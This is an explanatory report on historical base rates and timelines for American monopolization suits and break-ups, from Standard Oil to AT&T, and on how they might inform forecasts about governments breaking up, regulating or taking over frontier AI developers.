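# Base rates for societies reining in dominant firms and what they imply for AI forecasts

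## What counts as reining in a firm, and how to count it

A dominant firm is a company with lasting power over prices, entry or public decisions in its field, whether or not a court has called it a monopoly. For centuries, governments have tried to constrain such firms by revoking their charters, setting prices by commission, suing them, forcing them to split, and occasionally taking them over. In the United States, most of the lawsuits rest on Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes monopolization an offence. Size alone does not break this law. Phillips (2019) explained in *We Need to Talk*, a speech he gave while a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), that the government has to show that the firm holds a monopoly and that it did something anticompetitive to get or keep it.

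Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may be the next firms that governments try to constrain. Forecasters can sensibly start by asking how often governments have succeeded in constraining other firms. The answer varies considerably with what counts as success and which firms are included.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred, used as the starting point of a forecast. The cases the forecaster treats as comparable are the reference class. Beck notes in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* that people often use "base rate" interchangeably with "outside view" and other terms. But the outside view is the broader habit of looking at how similar cases turned out before looking at the details of the case at hand. The inside view is reasoning from those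 details.

Forecasts about dominant firms need two base rates, one for whether a firm is reined in and one for how long that takes. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) illustrates the difference with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. The members each wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and their estimates ran from 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took another eight years to finish.

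Flyvbjerg's method has three steps: choose a class, work out the distribution of outcomes in it, and place the new case in that distribution. The class has to be broad enough for the statistics to be meaningful and narrow enough for the cases to be comparable. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives 20 to 30 past projects as typically enough to get started. For dominant firms, the two requirements soon conflict. *Failed Expectations*, Kovacic's (1989) history of American attempts to break up monopolies, draws on well over a hundred cases, ranging from Standard Oil to a dispute about reconstituted lemon juice. Limiting the class to firms that closely resemble an AI developer might leave only five.

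*Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter of course notes on forecasting, illustrates with an example how much the choice of reference class can matter. The question, in November 2021, was whether Joe Biden would still be president on 1 November 2024.

- Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which gives 84%.
- Five presidents had left office earlier in their terms than the point Biden had already reached. Without them the figure is 49 of 53, or 92%.
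- Biden was also a man of 78, and actuarial tables gave such a man about an 85% chance of surviving the term.

Biden was still president on the day, but that doesn't show which class was right. The probability of an event can change with how we classify it, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief.

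In antitrust, the gap can be wider than in the Biden example. Phillips cites figures showing that fewer than 20% of the US government's single-firm monopolization cases ended in substantial divestiture, the forced sale or spin-off of part of a firm. Without the merger cases, the share drops below 10%. A forecaster's starting point can therefore halve depending on whether the firm grew by buying rivals or by building its own business.

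Forecasters may also be tempted to tailor the class until it gives the answer they want. One example is a 2016 article that put Donald Trump in a class of media-friendly candidates who "could never be president", observed that no such candidate had ever won, and estimated his chance at 3%. *Base Rates and Reference Classes*, which recounts this example, proposes using the simplest class available or averaging over many. Averaging helps, but the forum post *Multitudinous outside views* points out that forecasters must still start from some idea of which events are similar, and that there is no clear test of whether that idea is good.

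### Five outcomes

A conduct remedy is an order that changes what a firm may do but leaves it whole. It may forbid the firm to repeat what it did, or it may add duties, such as selling to rivals or letting them connect to a network. A structural remedy changes what the firm owns or which businesses it may be in. The main form is divestiture, and a large divestiture is commonly called a "break-up". *Competition And Monopoly*, a U.S. Department of Justice report that the department withdrew in May 2009, places the two types at opposite ends of a spectrum, with many real orders combining both. It is simplest to file a mixed order under its most drastic part. Either type can come from a judgment after trial or from a consent decree, a settlement between government and firm that a court makes binding. A count of only trial verdicts would miss the break-up of AT&T, which settled.

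Rate regulation is public control of the prices a firm may charge. It requires no lawsuit or finding of wrongdoing, and a commission usually administers it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) traces the American model to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate railroads. It also describes the model's later extension to communications and energy, often on the theory that one supplier can serve such markets more cheaply than several.

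In a public takeover, the state assumes ownership or operation of the firm, temporarily or permanently. Dissolution ends the firm. A state could dissolve a chartered company, to which it had given a trading monopoly and often powers of government, by cancelling its charter. American antitrust lawyers use "dissolution" for a milder remedy. Kovacic explains that it covers liquidating a holding company or spinning off subsidiaries that the firm had absorbed by merger. The businesses continue under separate management, so these cases count as structural remedies.

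### Formal and effective constraint

A formal constraint is a binding legal limit on a firm, whatever its effect. An effective constraint is a formal constraint that measurably reduced the firm's power or the harm complained of. Enough formal constraints are ineffective that a base rate for one kind is a poor guide to the other. The U.S. Department of Justice compared a monopolization judgment without a proper remedy to "winning a battle but losing the war", and Kovacic put cases in which the government proved its claim but obtained no significant divestiture in a separate category. The best known of these is the 1945 judgment against Alcoa, the aluminium producer.

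Harsher remedies are not reliably more effective, so the severity of a court order, though easy to determine, is a poor measure of whether it worked. The FTC's 1975 settlement with Xerox required the company to license its copier patents but let it keep all its businesses. Kovacic cites work by the economist Timothy Bresnahan that found favourable net effects, including new entry into the copier market, though other economists criticized the settlement. The order against Standard Oil was about the harshest in American history, and scholars still dispute whether it helped consumers.

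Effective constraint is also much harder to establish than formal constraint because, as the U.S. Department of Justice conceded, there is generally no way to know how competition would have fared without the remedy. Base rates for effective constraint therefore depend on arguments about what would have happened otherwise, while those for formal constraint can be based on court records.

The definition can also miss successes. Kovacic mentions a 1978 study by Don Waldman which concluded that merely filing some suits had led dominant firms to change their behaviour and let competitors in. If the government then lost or dropped the case, there was no formal constraint, so the case counts as a failure.

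### Three denominators

A base rate is a fraction, and most of the confusion in this field comes from its denominator. In an invented example, a country has had 100 dominant firms, and its government acted against 40 of them. Of those 40, 20 lost in court or settled on binding terms, and the government broke up 8.

| Denominator | Break-ups | Rate | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dominant firms | 8 of 100 | 8% | How likely is a break-up, knowing only that the firm is dominant? |
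| Firms a government acted against | 8 of 40 | 20% | How likely is a break-up once a government has opened a case? |
| Firms that lost | 8 of 20 | 40% | How likely is a break-up once the government has won? |

All three rates describe the same history. The 8% is also the chance that a government acts (40%) times the chance that it wins if it acts (50%) times the chance of a break-up if it wins (40%).

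Published figures mostly cover firms that a government acted against, or the suits themselves, because lawsuits leave records that undisturbed dominance does not. Kovacic counted 145 federal monopolization cases from 1890 to the late 1980s, of which 34 (23%) produced substantial divestiture. Applying that rate to an AI developer that no government has sued assumes that a government will act. Calculating a rate for all dominant firms requires a list that includes those never sued. *The Decline of Dominant Firms, 1905–1929* (Caves, Fortunato and Ghemawat, 1984) comes closer to this, with a set of 42 once-dominant American manufacturers.

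The fraction also depends on two smaller choices. The first is whether to count cases or firms. The government brought four significant monopolization suits against du Pont over the century and three against Kodak, so the 145 cases involve fewer than 145 firms. The second is the threshold for success. The legal scholar Richard Posner found 32 cases with significant divestiture in a 1970 study but only 24 in a 1976 book that covered more years. Kovacic, who built on the larger number, suspects that the book applied a stricter test of "substantial". If so, that test excluded at least a quarter of the cases in the earlier count.

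### Three clocks

The time it took to rein in a firm can also be measured in different ways. The dominance clock runs from the start of the firm's dominance to the order against it. The action clock runs from the start of official action to the order. The completion clock runs from the order until the firm has carried it out. Standard Oil's trust dated from 1882, the federal suit began in 1906, and the Supreme Court upheld the break-up in 1911, so the dominance clock gives 29 years and the action clock gives five. The years on the action clock are also on the dominance clock, so adding all three clocks together counts those years twice.

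Each starting point has drawbacks. Dominance rarely begins on a clear date, and 1882 is a convenient choice for Standard Oil but not an obvious one. Official action could begin with an investigation or a formal complaint. The complaint is easier to date, but using it makes governments look quicker than they were. Completion can come long after the order if the firm appeals or its assets are hard to separate.

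The action clock suits forecasts about a firm already in court, but used alone it will give dates that are too early for a firm that no government has acted against. The completion clock matters most in fast-moving industries. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, whom the U.S. Department of Justice quotes, complained that "the victim was already dead" by the time each round of the Microsoft litigation had produced a cure.

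### Counting errors

The cases people remember tend to be those in which something happened. Geddes (1990) shows in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* how selecting cases by their outcome can mislead. Scholars who studied a few fast-growing economies had concluded that repressing labour promotes growth, but the pattern vanished once Geddes added the slow-growing ones. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) accordingly recommends including both successful and unsuccessful cases in the reference class.

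Most of the suits that Kovacic counted fall in three periods, 1904–1920, 1937–1956 and 1969–1982. Suits from the same period share legal doctrine and a political mood, so 145 suits carry less information than 145 independent cases would.

The count leaves out unfinished cases. This may barely affect the success rate, but it distorts estimates of duration more. The slowest cases are the most likely to still be open, so an average over closed cases underestimates how long cases take.

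Finally, a fall in market share after a court order is weak evidence that the order caused it, because a firm may decline for other reasons. According to Phillips, Standard Oil's share had already fallen from about 85% to about 65% by the time of the break-up, as rivals tapped new oil fields. In theory, a dominant firm can even benefit from giving up share slowly while it collects high profits, and Caves and colleagues found that their 42 manufacturers behaved much as the theory predicts.

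### The questions to forecast

A government could rein in a frontier AI developer by breaking it up, placing it under binding regulation, or taking it over. Each of these outcomes needs a threshold before anyone can estimate how likely it is by a given date.

For a break-up, the natural threshold is a binding order or settlement that requires the developer to divest a substantial part of its business. But Google trains frontier models inside a much larger company, so an order to sell an advertising business would meet this threshold while leaving the AI work untouched. A forecaster should say in advance whether the divested part has to include AI.

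On a loose reading, binding regulation already exists, because California has a transparency law for frontier developers. A federal statute was still only a prospect in mid-2026, according to State of AI's *federal vs state ai regulation*. But railroad commissions could do far more than require firms to publish information. A threshold closer to the historical cases would require that a public body can forbid or set conditions on a developer's central decisions, such as its prices or the release of a model.

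"Taken over" is the vaguest of the three. After the US Department of War's confrontation with Anthropic in early 2026, the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cautioned that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. The definition can change a forecast a great deal. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* reports a forecasting workshop they ran with eleven participants, who gave, on average, a 34% chance that a project led by the US government would be the first to build a specified kind of advanced AI, assuming that someone in the United States built it first and did so by 2035. The largest share, 14 points, was for a government-led consortium, while a nationalized company accounted for 4 points and legal compulsion of a private company for 3. Only those last 7 points clearly involve the state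 taking control of an unwilling firm, and they exclude cases where the government lets a company build the system and then seizes it.

The date of a break-up also needs a careful definition. Suppose a government sues a developer in 2027 and wins a divestiture order in 2034, but the sale doesn't close until 2036. A forecast of "a break-up by 2035" would be right if we use the date of the order, but not if we use the date of the sale.

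## How often American monopolization suits led to break-ups

Three scholars have counted how often the US government's monopolization cases ended in break-ups, and each found a rate of about one in five. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because they counted different things. The rate also differs greatly between two kinds of firm. The government has broken up many companies and associations that brought rivals together, but hardly any that grew from within.

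### Posner and Kovacic

Richard Posner's 1976 book covers the single-firm monopolization suits that the Justice Department filed from 1890 to 1974. Of 125 suits, 118 had ended in a decision or a settlement, and the other seven presumably had no result yet. Of the 118, 24 (20%) had produced substantial divestiture. The suit against AT&T, filed in November 1974, was still open, so those 24 do not include one of the two most famous American break-ups.

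The figure of 24 is the lower of Posner's two. His earlier *A Statistical Study of Antitrust Enforcement* (1970) found 32, perhaps because it used a looser test of "substantial", as Kovacic suspects.

Kovacic's count largely extends Posner's. He took the 125 suits from the book and added two later ones by the Justice Department and nine by the FTC, which makes 136 suits against single firms. He also included nine suits in which the agencies accused several firms of gaining or keeping monopoly power together, for a total of 145. For the break-ups, though, he started with the 32 in the 1970 article and added two, AT&T and an FTC settlement with the citrus cooperative Sunkist, which gives 34 of 145, or 23%.

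The numerator and denominator of this fraction come from different works by Posner, who may have used different rules in each. Starting from the book's 24 instead would give 26 of 145, or 18%, so the meaning of one adjective changes the result by about five percentage points.

### Crandall

Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, started again from the case records. He went through more than 4,000 entries in the abstracts of the legal publisher CCH, covering 1890 to 1996, and kept the monopolization cases that the government had won or settled. He found 423 with enough information to classify and set aside another 34 without it. Of the 423, 87 were criminal cases, all of which ended in fines. The other 336 were civil cases with these remedies:

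- 172 (51%) were conduct remedies.
- 69 (21%) were compulsory licences, which oblige a firm to let others use its patents or other intellectual property.
- 95 (28%) were structural remedies.

Of the 95 structural remedies, 63 (19% of the civil cases) were divestitures or dissolutions. The other 32 restricted a firm's business without separating any of its assets, for example by barring it from offering certain products. This second group is defined rather broadly, since it includes orders to sell products as well as lease them, which look more like conduct remedies.

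Kovacic describes compulsory licensing as a remedy with structural implications, and adding the 69 licences would raise the structural share to 49%. The same 336 cases therefore yield 19%, 28% or 49%, depending on which remedies are counted, and only the 19% figure measures break-ups.

### Why the counts cannot be pooled

| Count | Period | Cases in the denominator | Break-ups | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
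| Posner's 1976 book | 1890–1974 | 118 Justice Department suits against single firms, won, lost or settled | 24 | 20% |
| Kovacic | 1890–late 1980s | 145 federal suits, nine of them against groups of firms, whatever the result | 34 | 23% |
| Crandall | 1890–1996 | 336 civil cases that the government won or settled | 63 | 19% |

Adding up the columns, which gives 121 break-ups in 599 cases, would count many cases two or three times. Kovacic took 125 of his 145 suits from Posner, so their counts are nearly the same count with different cut-off dates. Crandall's list also includes the famous break-ups, such as Standard Oil and American Tobacco.

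The studies also use different denominators. Posner and Kovacic give the chance of a break-up once the government has sued, whereas Crandall leaves out the cases the government lost, and so gives the chance once it has won or settled.

*Criminal Enforcement of Section 2* (2022) gives some idea of how much an inclusion rule can matter. It lists 168 criminal monopolization cases that the Justice Department brought, starting in 1903, almost twice Crandall's 87. Both counts draw on CCH publications. Some of the extra cases must be ones that the government lost or dropped, and Crandall's search may have missed others.

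Nine of the 63 break-ups on Crandall's list are cases against bodies with "association" in their name, including those of barbers' suppliers, florists and the roll bakers of Greater New York. Dissolving an association of bakers may well stop them from fixing the price of rolls, but it leaves every bakery intact, so the case is weak evidence of whether a government could divide a large company.

Crandall leaves out losses and includes trade associations, and both choices should push his rate above the other two. It is slightly lower instead, presumably because his search also picked up many minor cases that ended in conduct orders. If so, the three rates are close because the differences in which cases were counted happen to cancel out.

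### Merged firms and firms that grew from within

Crandall sorted the 63 break-ups by the government's complaint. Forty-three involved coordination between firms, such as price-fixing, and 17 involved mergers and acquisitions. The other three each involved a single firm and neither of these complaints. They came from suits against IBM (1952), the Kansas City Star newspaper (1953) and AT&T (1974). IBM had to shed some of its capacity for making punched cards, and the Star had to sell its radio and television stations, but only AT&T lost a large part of its main business.

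A company that has recently bought a rival is easier to break up because it often still has two sets of factories, managers and customers, and everyone knows that each half can survive alone because it used to. A court only has to separate the two businesses again. When a company grew from within, the court has to decide where to divide it without knowing whether each part will be a viable business.

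Judges have taken the practical difficulty of splitting a firm seriously. In 1953, the government asked a court to divide United Shoe Machinery into three companies. The judge, Charles Wyzanski, refused because the firm made its machines in a single plant, with one foundry, one laboratory and one labour force. In 1950, the judge who decided on Alcoa's remedy worried that there were too few experienced managers to run a second aluminium company, and that a split would damage Alcoa's research department.

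Even the trial judge who ordered that Microsoft be split in two had doubts about it. Four months before the order, he told reporters that he was unsure he was "competent to do that", according to press reports that the D.C. Circuit (2001) recounted when it heard Microsoft's appeal.

Another reason is that courts try to fit the remedy to the offence. Phillips argues that Standard Oil, the most famous break-up, is a weak precedent for dividing a firm over its conduct, because the Supreme Court justified the break-up on the ground that the combination itself was illegal. Undoing an illegal merger is the obvious remedy. But if the offence is, say, a set of exclusive contracts, a court can ban the contracts, and the government has to explain why that isn't enough.

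How a firm grew is only a rough guide to how easily a court can break it up. The most important factor is whether the firm has units that can be separated at the time of the order. American Tobacco was formed through mergers, but it had combined its operations so thoroughly that, as Kovacic notes, the 1911 decree had to create new companies out of it. Standard Oil was easier to break up because the court could give shareholders their stock in existing subsidiaries. AT&T, which Crandall treats as a single firm, was also easier to break up than it might have been, because separate operating companies already ran its local telephone service.

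The boundaries between merged businesses tend to disappear over time. Between 2001 and 2020, the antitrust agencies secured 37 divestitures that undid completed mergers. In most of these cases, the government filed its complaint within two years of the deal, and the longest gap was five years and one month.

Some evidence suggests that the difficulty of breaking up a company is exaggerated. A column published by Competition Policy International (2022) cites a Bain & Company study of some forty companies that chose to break themselves up. Their one-time costs averaged about 1% of revenues, and most of this was administrative expense in the first year. But these companies could choose where to split, and companies with no good place to split presumably don't volunteer. The study is therefore better evidence about firms that are easy to divide, like Standard Oil, than about firms like United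 Shoe.

### Whether Crandall's classification drives the result

Crandall disclosed that he had consulted for Microsoft in its antitrust case. He published his working paper in March 2001, while Microsoft was appealing the order to break it up, and his finding that such orders were extremely rare suited the company. This is a good reason to check how much the finding depends on his choices, though it doesn't make the finding wrong.

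Some of his classifications are odd. His main list puts United Shoe under mergers, but a second table puts it among the firms that grew without them, on the ground that mergers were not a major source of its position. (United Shoe had to sell some assets fifteen years after Wyzanski declined to divide it.) The main list puts Alcoa under coordination, but he calls it a single-firm monopoly in the text. Standard Oil is also under coordination, though it would fit just as well under mergers. He classes AT&T as a single firm even though it had bought many local telephone companies in the early twentieth century.

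Correcting these makes little difference. Moving only United Shoe gives four break-ups of internally grown firms instead of three, and moving only AT&T, in the other direction, gives two. Standard Oil would only switch between two groups of combinations, and Alcoa's order was not one of the 63 break-ups. Two to four of 63 is about 3% to 6%. The obscure cases may contain more mistakes, but it would take many to make this kind of break-up look common.

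Crandall reports that only three of the 95 structural remedies, or 3.2%, were break-ups of internally grown firms. A forecaster needs the share of cases against such firms that led to a break-up, and people are likely to confuse the two figures. Crandall can't supply the second because he sorted only the 95 cases with structural remedies. If 30 of his 336 civil cases had been against internally grown firms, three break-ups would be a rate of 10%, but if 150 had been, the rate would be 2%. His classification shows that these break-ups are rare, but not whether that is because courts refuse them or because the government seldom brings such cases.

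### Counts that go past 1996

The 2001 edition of Posner's book extends the series to 1999 and comes closer to the right number. It is the source of the figures Phillips cites, under 20% overall and under 10% without the merger cases. The second figure has the right denominator because it covers suits over a single firm's conduct, including those the government lost. It still doesn't perfectly match internally grown firms, because a company can be sued over its conduct after growing by merger, as AT&T was.

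According to Phillips, the overall share is also under 20% if the series stops in 1939. But the rate may not have been stable, judging by the best-known suits. Kovacic names eleven that the Justice Department brought between 1906 and 1917 seeking divestiture, against firms including American Tobacco, Eastman Kodak and U.S. Steel. Crandall lists eight of them as divestitures or dissolutions. Many of these firms were formed in the merger wave at the turn of the century.

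Kovacic also names twelve targets from the campaign of 1969–1982:

- Eight of the cases collapsed or failed, including those against IBM, Exxon and Kellogg.
- Xerox had to license its patents.
- Borden, the maker of the reconstituted lemon juice, had to change its pricing and promotion.
- AT&T and Sunkist were the only two that ended in divestiture.

Eight of eleven and two of twelve are small samples of prominent cases, and neither is a base rate for all suits in its period. But the difference is large enough to matter, and Crandall's list also shows a decline. Of his 63 break-ups, 60 came from suits the government had filed by early 1964, and only three came from later suits.

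Part of the explanation is that the easy cases, which involved mergers, are no longer brought as monopolization suits. Phillips points out that the government now reviews large mergers before they happen and has a separate statute for challenging them, so most modern monopolization suits are about conduct. The older counts include many merger cases, which is a reason to trust the figure of under 10% more than the overall one, even for a forecast about an unspecified dominant firm.

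No comparable count seems to exist for the years after 1999, but there is evidence on how many cases the government filed. Adkinson, Grimm and Bryan (2008) report in *Enforcement of Section 2 of the Sherman Act* that the two federal antitrust agencies filed only four new cases against dominant firms between 1981 and early 1989, the fewest in any comparable period since 1890. From 2000 to 2008, the Justice Department filed no new monopolization cases. It finished two cases from the 1990s, against Microsoft and the artificial-tooth maker Dentsply, and won conduct remedies in both.

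*In Defense of Breakups* (Van Loo, 2020) observes that the government had not broken up a large company in recent decades, and attributes this partly to scepticism about break-ups as a remedy, even after the government has proved its case. That may be right, but there were so few suits that the absence of break-ups would not be surprising even if the rate had stayed at 10%. Ten suits at that rate would produce no break-up about a third of the time. The suits against technology companies since 1998 are a better test of whether courts have become less willing to order break-ups.

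### Which kind of firm the AI developers are

OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, are much closer to the firms that grew internally. Both have bought smaller companies, but they developed their main models themselves. The worries about breaking up Alcoa and United Shoe apply fairly directly to a firm whose value lies in one research staff working on one family of models.

A court could in theory order Google to undo its 2014 purchase of the London laboratory DeepMind. But in 2023 Google combined DeepMind with its own research group, Google Brain, and the joint organization has built the company's Gemini models. The purchase is also more than twice as old as the oldest merger that the agencies undid between 2001 and 2020.

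Meta and xAI could be broken up more easily, by undoing past acquisitions and mergers, but that would leave each company's AI work in one piece. Meta built its AI laboratory itself, after buying Instagram and shortly before buying WhatsApp. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, merged with the social network X in 2025 and with the rocket company SpaceX in 2026.

Even undoing a past merger, the easier kind of break-up, faces obstacles. *Merger Breakups* (Patel 2020) notes that the antitrust agencies had already reviewed and cleared nearly every technology merger that critics wanted them to unwind, including Facebook's purchase of Instagram.

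A forecaster should therefore use different rates for different break-ups. The overall rate of around 20% is a reasonable starting point for an order that separates an AI developer from another business its owner acquired. For an order that divides the AI work itself, the forecaster should use Posner's figure of under 10%. Both rates apply only once the government has sued.

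## How long the major American cases took, from Standard Oil to AT&T

The seven best-known American monopolization suits took four to thirteen years to reach their first final outcome, with a median of about seven. The targets were Standard Oil, American Tobacco, U.S. Steel, Alcoa, United Shoe Machinery, IBM and AT&T. All but U.S. Steel had been dominant for at least 17 years when the government sued. Four of the suits ended in divestiture, one of them only after two decades.

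### The seven cases

The federal government sued **Standard Oil** in November 1906, after an Ohio court had struck down its original trust and its owners had rebuilt it in New Jersey. States had filed at least 20 suits against the company since 1904, according to Crandall. The trial court ruled for the government in November 1909. The Supreme Court upheld the break-up in May 1911, and the company carried it out later that year.

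**American Tobacco** dates from 1890, and by 1910 it made 86% of the country's cigarettes. The government sued in July 1907. The trial court's order would have shut the company out of interstate commerce until it restored competition. The Supreme Court thought this too drastic and told the trial court to work out a plan to divide the business. The trial court approved a plan in November 1911 and gave the company until February 1912 to complete it.

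The financier J. P. Morgan assembled **U.S. Steel** from the country's largest steelmakers in 1901. The government sued it in October 1911 and lost, first in the trial court in 1915 and then in the Supreme Court in March 1920. Kovacic attributes the end of the first wave of break-up suits to this defeat and the election of Warren Harding, whose administration was friendlier to big business.

**Alcoa's** patents protected its monopoly until 1909, and it remained the only American producer of new aluminium for roughly three more decades. The government sued it over restrictive contracts in 1912 and settled within weeks. The government sued again in April 1937, lost at trial in 1942 and won on appeal in March 1945, but the trial court refused to break up the company in July 1950.

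**United Shoe Machinery** began in 1899 by buying five makers of shoe machines. The government sued it in 1911, in 1915 and again in December 1947. In the last of these cases, Judge Wyzanski found in February 1953 that the company had monopolized its market, but he refused to order a divestiture and changed only the terms on which it leased and sold its machines. The Supreme Court upheld his decree in 1954. He finally ordered a divestiture in February 1969, sixteen years after refusing one (Crandall counts fifteen).

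The government first sued **IBM** for monopolization in 1952, over punched-card machines. It sued again, over computers, on 17 January 1969, the last business day of the Johnson administration, according to the 1982 news report *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position*. The trial was still running when the Justice Department dropped the case on 8 January 1982.

**AT&T** faced its first federal monopolization suit in 1913. In November 1974, the government filed the suit that broke up the company. The trial began in early 1981, and the parties settled on the day the IBM case ended. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984.

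| Firm | Dominance plain by | Suit filed | First final outcome | Divestiture complete | Years from dominance to suit | Years from suit to outcome | Years from suit to completed divestiture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1882 | Nov 1906 | Break-up upheld, May 1911 | Late 1911 | 24 | 4.5 | 5 |
| American Tobacco | 1890 | Jul 1907 | Break-up plan approved, Nov 1911 | Feb 1912 | 17 | 4.3 | 5 |
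| U.S. Steel | 1901 | Oct 1911 | Government lost, Mar 1920 | None | 10 | 8.3 | – |
| Alcoa | 1912 | Apr 1937 | Break-up refused, Jul 1950 | None | 25 | 13.2 | – |
| United Shoe | 1899 | Dec 1947 | Conduct decree upheld, May 1954 | Due Feb 1971 | 48 | 6.4 | 23 |
| IBM | 1952 | Jan 1969 | Suit dropped, Jan 1982 | None | 17 | 13.0 | – |
| AT&T | 1913 | Nov 1974 | Settled, Jan 1982 | Jan 1984 | 61 | 7.1 | 9 |
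| **Median** | | | | | **24** | **7.1** | **7 (four firms)** |

The dates of dominance are the least certain numbers in the table. For the four firms that began as combinations, the table uses the year of the combination. For Alcoa, IBM and AT&T, it uses the year of the first federal monopolization suit, since by then their dominance was plain enough for the government to challenge. IBM's date is debatable because the 1952 suit was not mainly about computers. In the later suit, the government accused IBM of excluding computer rivals from 1961 onward, and dating its dominance from that year would cut its gap from 17 years to eight. The median would still be 24 years, as it would if Alcoa's dominance were dated from its 1889 patent or United Shoe's from the 1911 suit.

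The median of seven years in the last column understates the typical wait for a break-up because it leaves out the three firms that were not broken up. If we count those three as taking longer than the other four, the median for all seven firms is 23 years. The government had completed a break-up within ten years of filing in three of the seven cases.

United Shoe's time in the table also depends on which outcome is counted. The table uses the first final outcome, a conduct decree 6.4 years after the suit. Using the order to divest, which came 21 years after the suit, would raise the median time from suit to outcome from 7.1 years to 8.3.

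The times are much longer when counted from the start of dominance to the divestiture order or settlement: 21 years for American Tobacco, 29 for Standard Oil, 69 for AT&T and 70 for United Shoe.

### Where the time went

A monopolization case starts with an investigation and a complaint. The two sides then collect evidence from each other (discovery) and present it at a trial. The loser usually appeals. If the government wins, the court has to design a remedy, the firm has to carry it out, and the court may supervise the result for years. A settlement can end the case at any point before judgment, but the firm still has to carry out the remedy.

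The Alcoa and IBM suits lasted almost exactly as long as each other but spent the time very differently:

| Stage | Alcoa, months | IBM, months |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to start of trial | 13 | 76 |
| Trial | 26 | 80 |
| End of trial to judgment | 23 | – |
| Judgment to appeal ruling | 32 | – |
| Appeal ruling to decision on remedy | 64 | – |
| **Total** | **158** | **156** |

The IBM case lasted thirteen years without reaching a verdict. The Alcoa case reached a verdict after just over five years, and the appeal and remedy took another eight.

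The table measures each case from the complaint, so it excludes any earlier investigation. The Justice Department had been investigating Alcoa for three years when it sued in 1937. Including those years would bring Alcoa's total to about sixteen.

**Discovery.** Alcoa's trial opened in June 1938, a few months before new federal rules of civil procedure gave each side much broader rights to demand documents and testimony from the other. Judges soon had more evidence to review. In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp.* (1950), Judge Wyzanski of the federal district court in Massachusetts excluded thousands of patents and other exhibits that the government had not specifically cited. He wrote that lawyers had to select from the mass of evidence produced by "almost unlimited pre-trial discovery" so that the court could study their selection in a reasonable time.

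By November 1978, the two sides in the IBM case had produced about 91 million pages of documents and taken more than 1,300 depositions (sworn interviews of witnesses). Some of this discovery took place after the trial had begun. AT&T's trial, like IBM's, started about six years after the complaint.

Some suits never got past discovery. The FTC spent eight years on discovery and other preliminaries in its case against Exxon and other oil companies, then dismissed it in 1981. According to Kovacic, both sides agreed then that discovery would take at least several more years.

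At trial, the government has to establish what the market is before it can prove that a firm has a monopoly. Alcoa's share could be 33%, 64% or over 90%, depending on whether recycled aluminium counted as competition and whether Alcoa's own use of its metal counted as supply. The trial judge used 33%. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), the Second Circuit chose the figure over 90% instead, and remarked that 33% would certainly not have been a monopoly.

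In the Alcoa trial, 155 witnesses testified and the record ran to about 58,000 pages, according to the judge's count in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1941). He then took more than a year to reach a decision, which he delivered aloud between 30 September and 9 October 1941. He needed another nine months to complete 407 written findings of fact.

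IBM's trial opened on 19 May 1975, according to History of Information's *The Antitrust Case, U.S. v. IBM, is Tried and Eventually Withdrawn*. Over the next six and a half years, it took up about 700 trial days and produced 17,000 exhibits and a transcript of over 104,000 pages. The trial averaged only about two days a week, so its length reflects the court's schedule as well as the amount of evidence.

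The case also ran through the terms of five presidents, nine attorneys general and seven heads of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Johnson, the first of the presidents, had three days left in office when it began. Each change of leadership gave someone who had not brought the suit a chance to drop it, and in 1982 William Baxter, the head of the division, did. Ending the case still took a while, and an appeals court had to order the trial judge to dismiss it.

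The Supreme Court upheld the Standard Oil break-up 18 months after the trial court's ruling, and the United Shoe decree after 15 months. Other appeals took longer for reasons that had little to do with the evidence. The Court heard arguments in the U.S. Steel case in 1917 but did not rehear them until October 1919, after the First World War. In the Alcoa case, so many justices disqualified themselves because they had worked on the government's side that the Court did not have the six it needed to decide the case. Congress had to change the law so that three appeals judges could decide it instead. The case was referred to those judges 21 months after the government petitioned for an appeal.

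Designing a break-up need not take long, even when the firm does not divide neatly. The lower court had to create new companies out of American Tobacco, but it approved a plan about six months after the Supreme Court's ruling. AT&T took two years to separate its local companies after agreeing to do so.

Alcoa's remedy took more than five years, 40% of the length of the case, partly because the appeals court wanted to see how the sale of the government's wartime aluminium plants affected competition before anyone decided whether to divide Alcoa. The final judgment of 1950 made eleven large shareholders choose between their stakes in Alcoa and its Canadian affiliate, but it let Alcoa keep its plants.

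A court can be left supervising its order long after the suit has formally ended. The Alcoa judgment let the government return to court within five years if competition proved too weak. The government asked to extend that period by five years, but the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York refused in *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1957), noting that the parties had been litigating for over twenty years.

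The United Shoe case had an even longer aftermath. The 1953 decree required both sides to report on its effects on 1 January 1965. That day, the government asked the court to split the company in two, saying it still dominated the market. Wyzanski refused, saying the decree was slowly working as he had intended. In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery Corp.* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed him and held that if the decree had not restored competition after ten years, he had to try something stronger.

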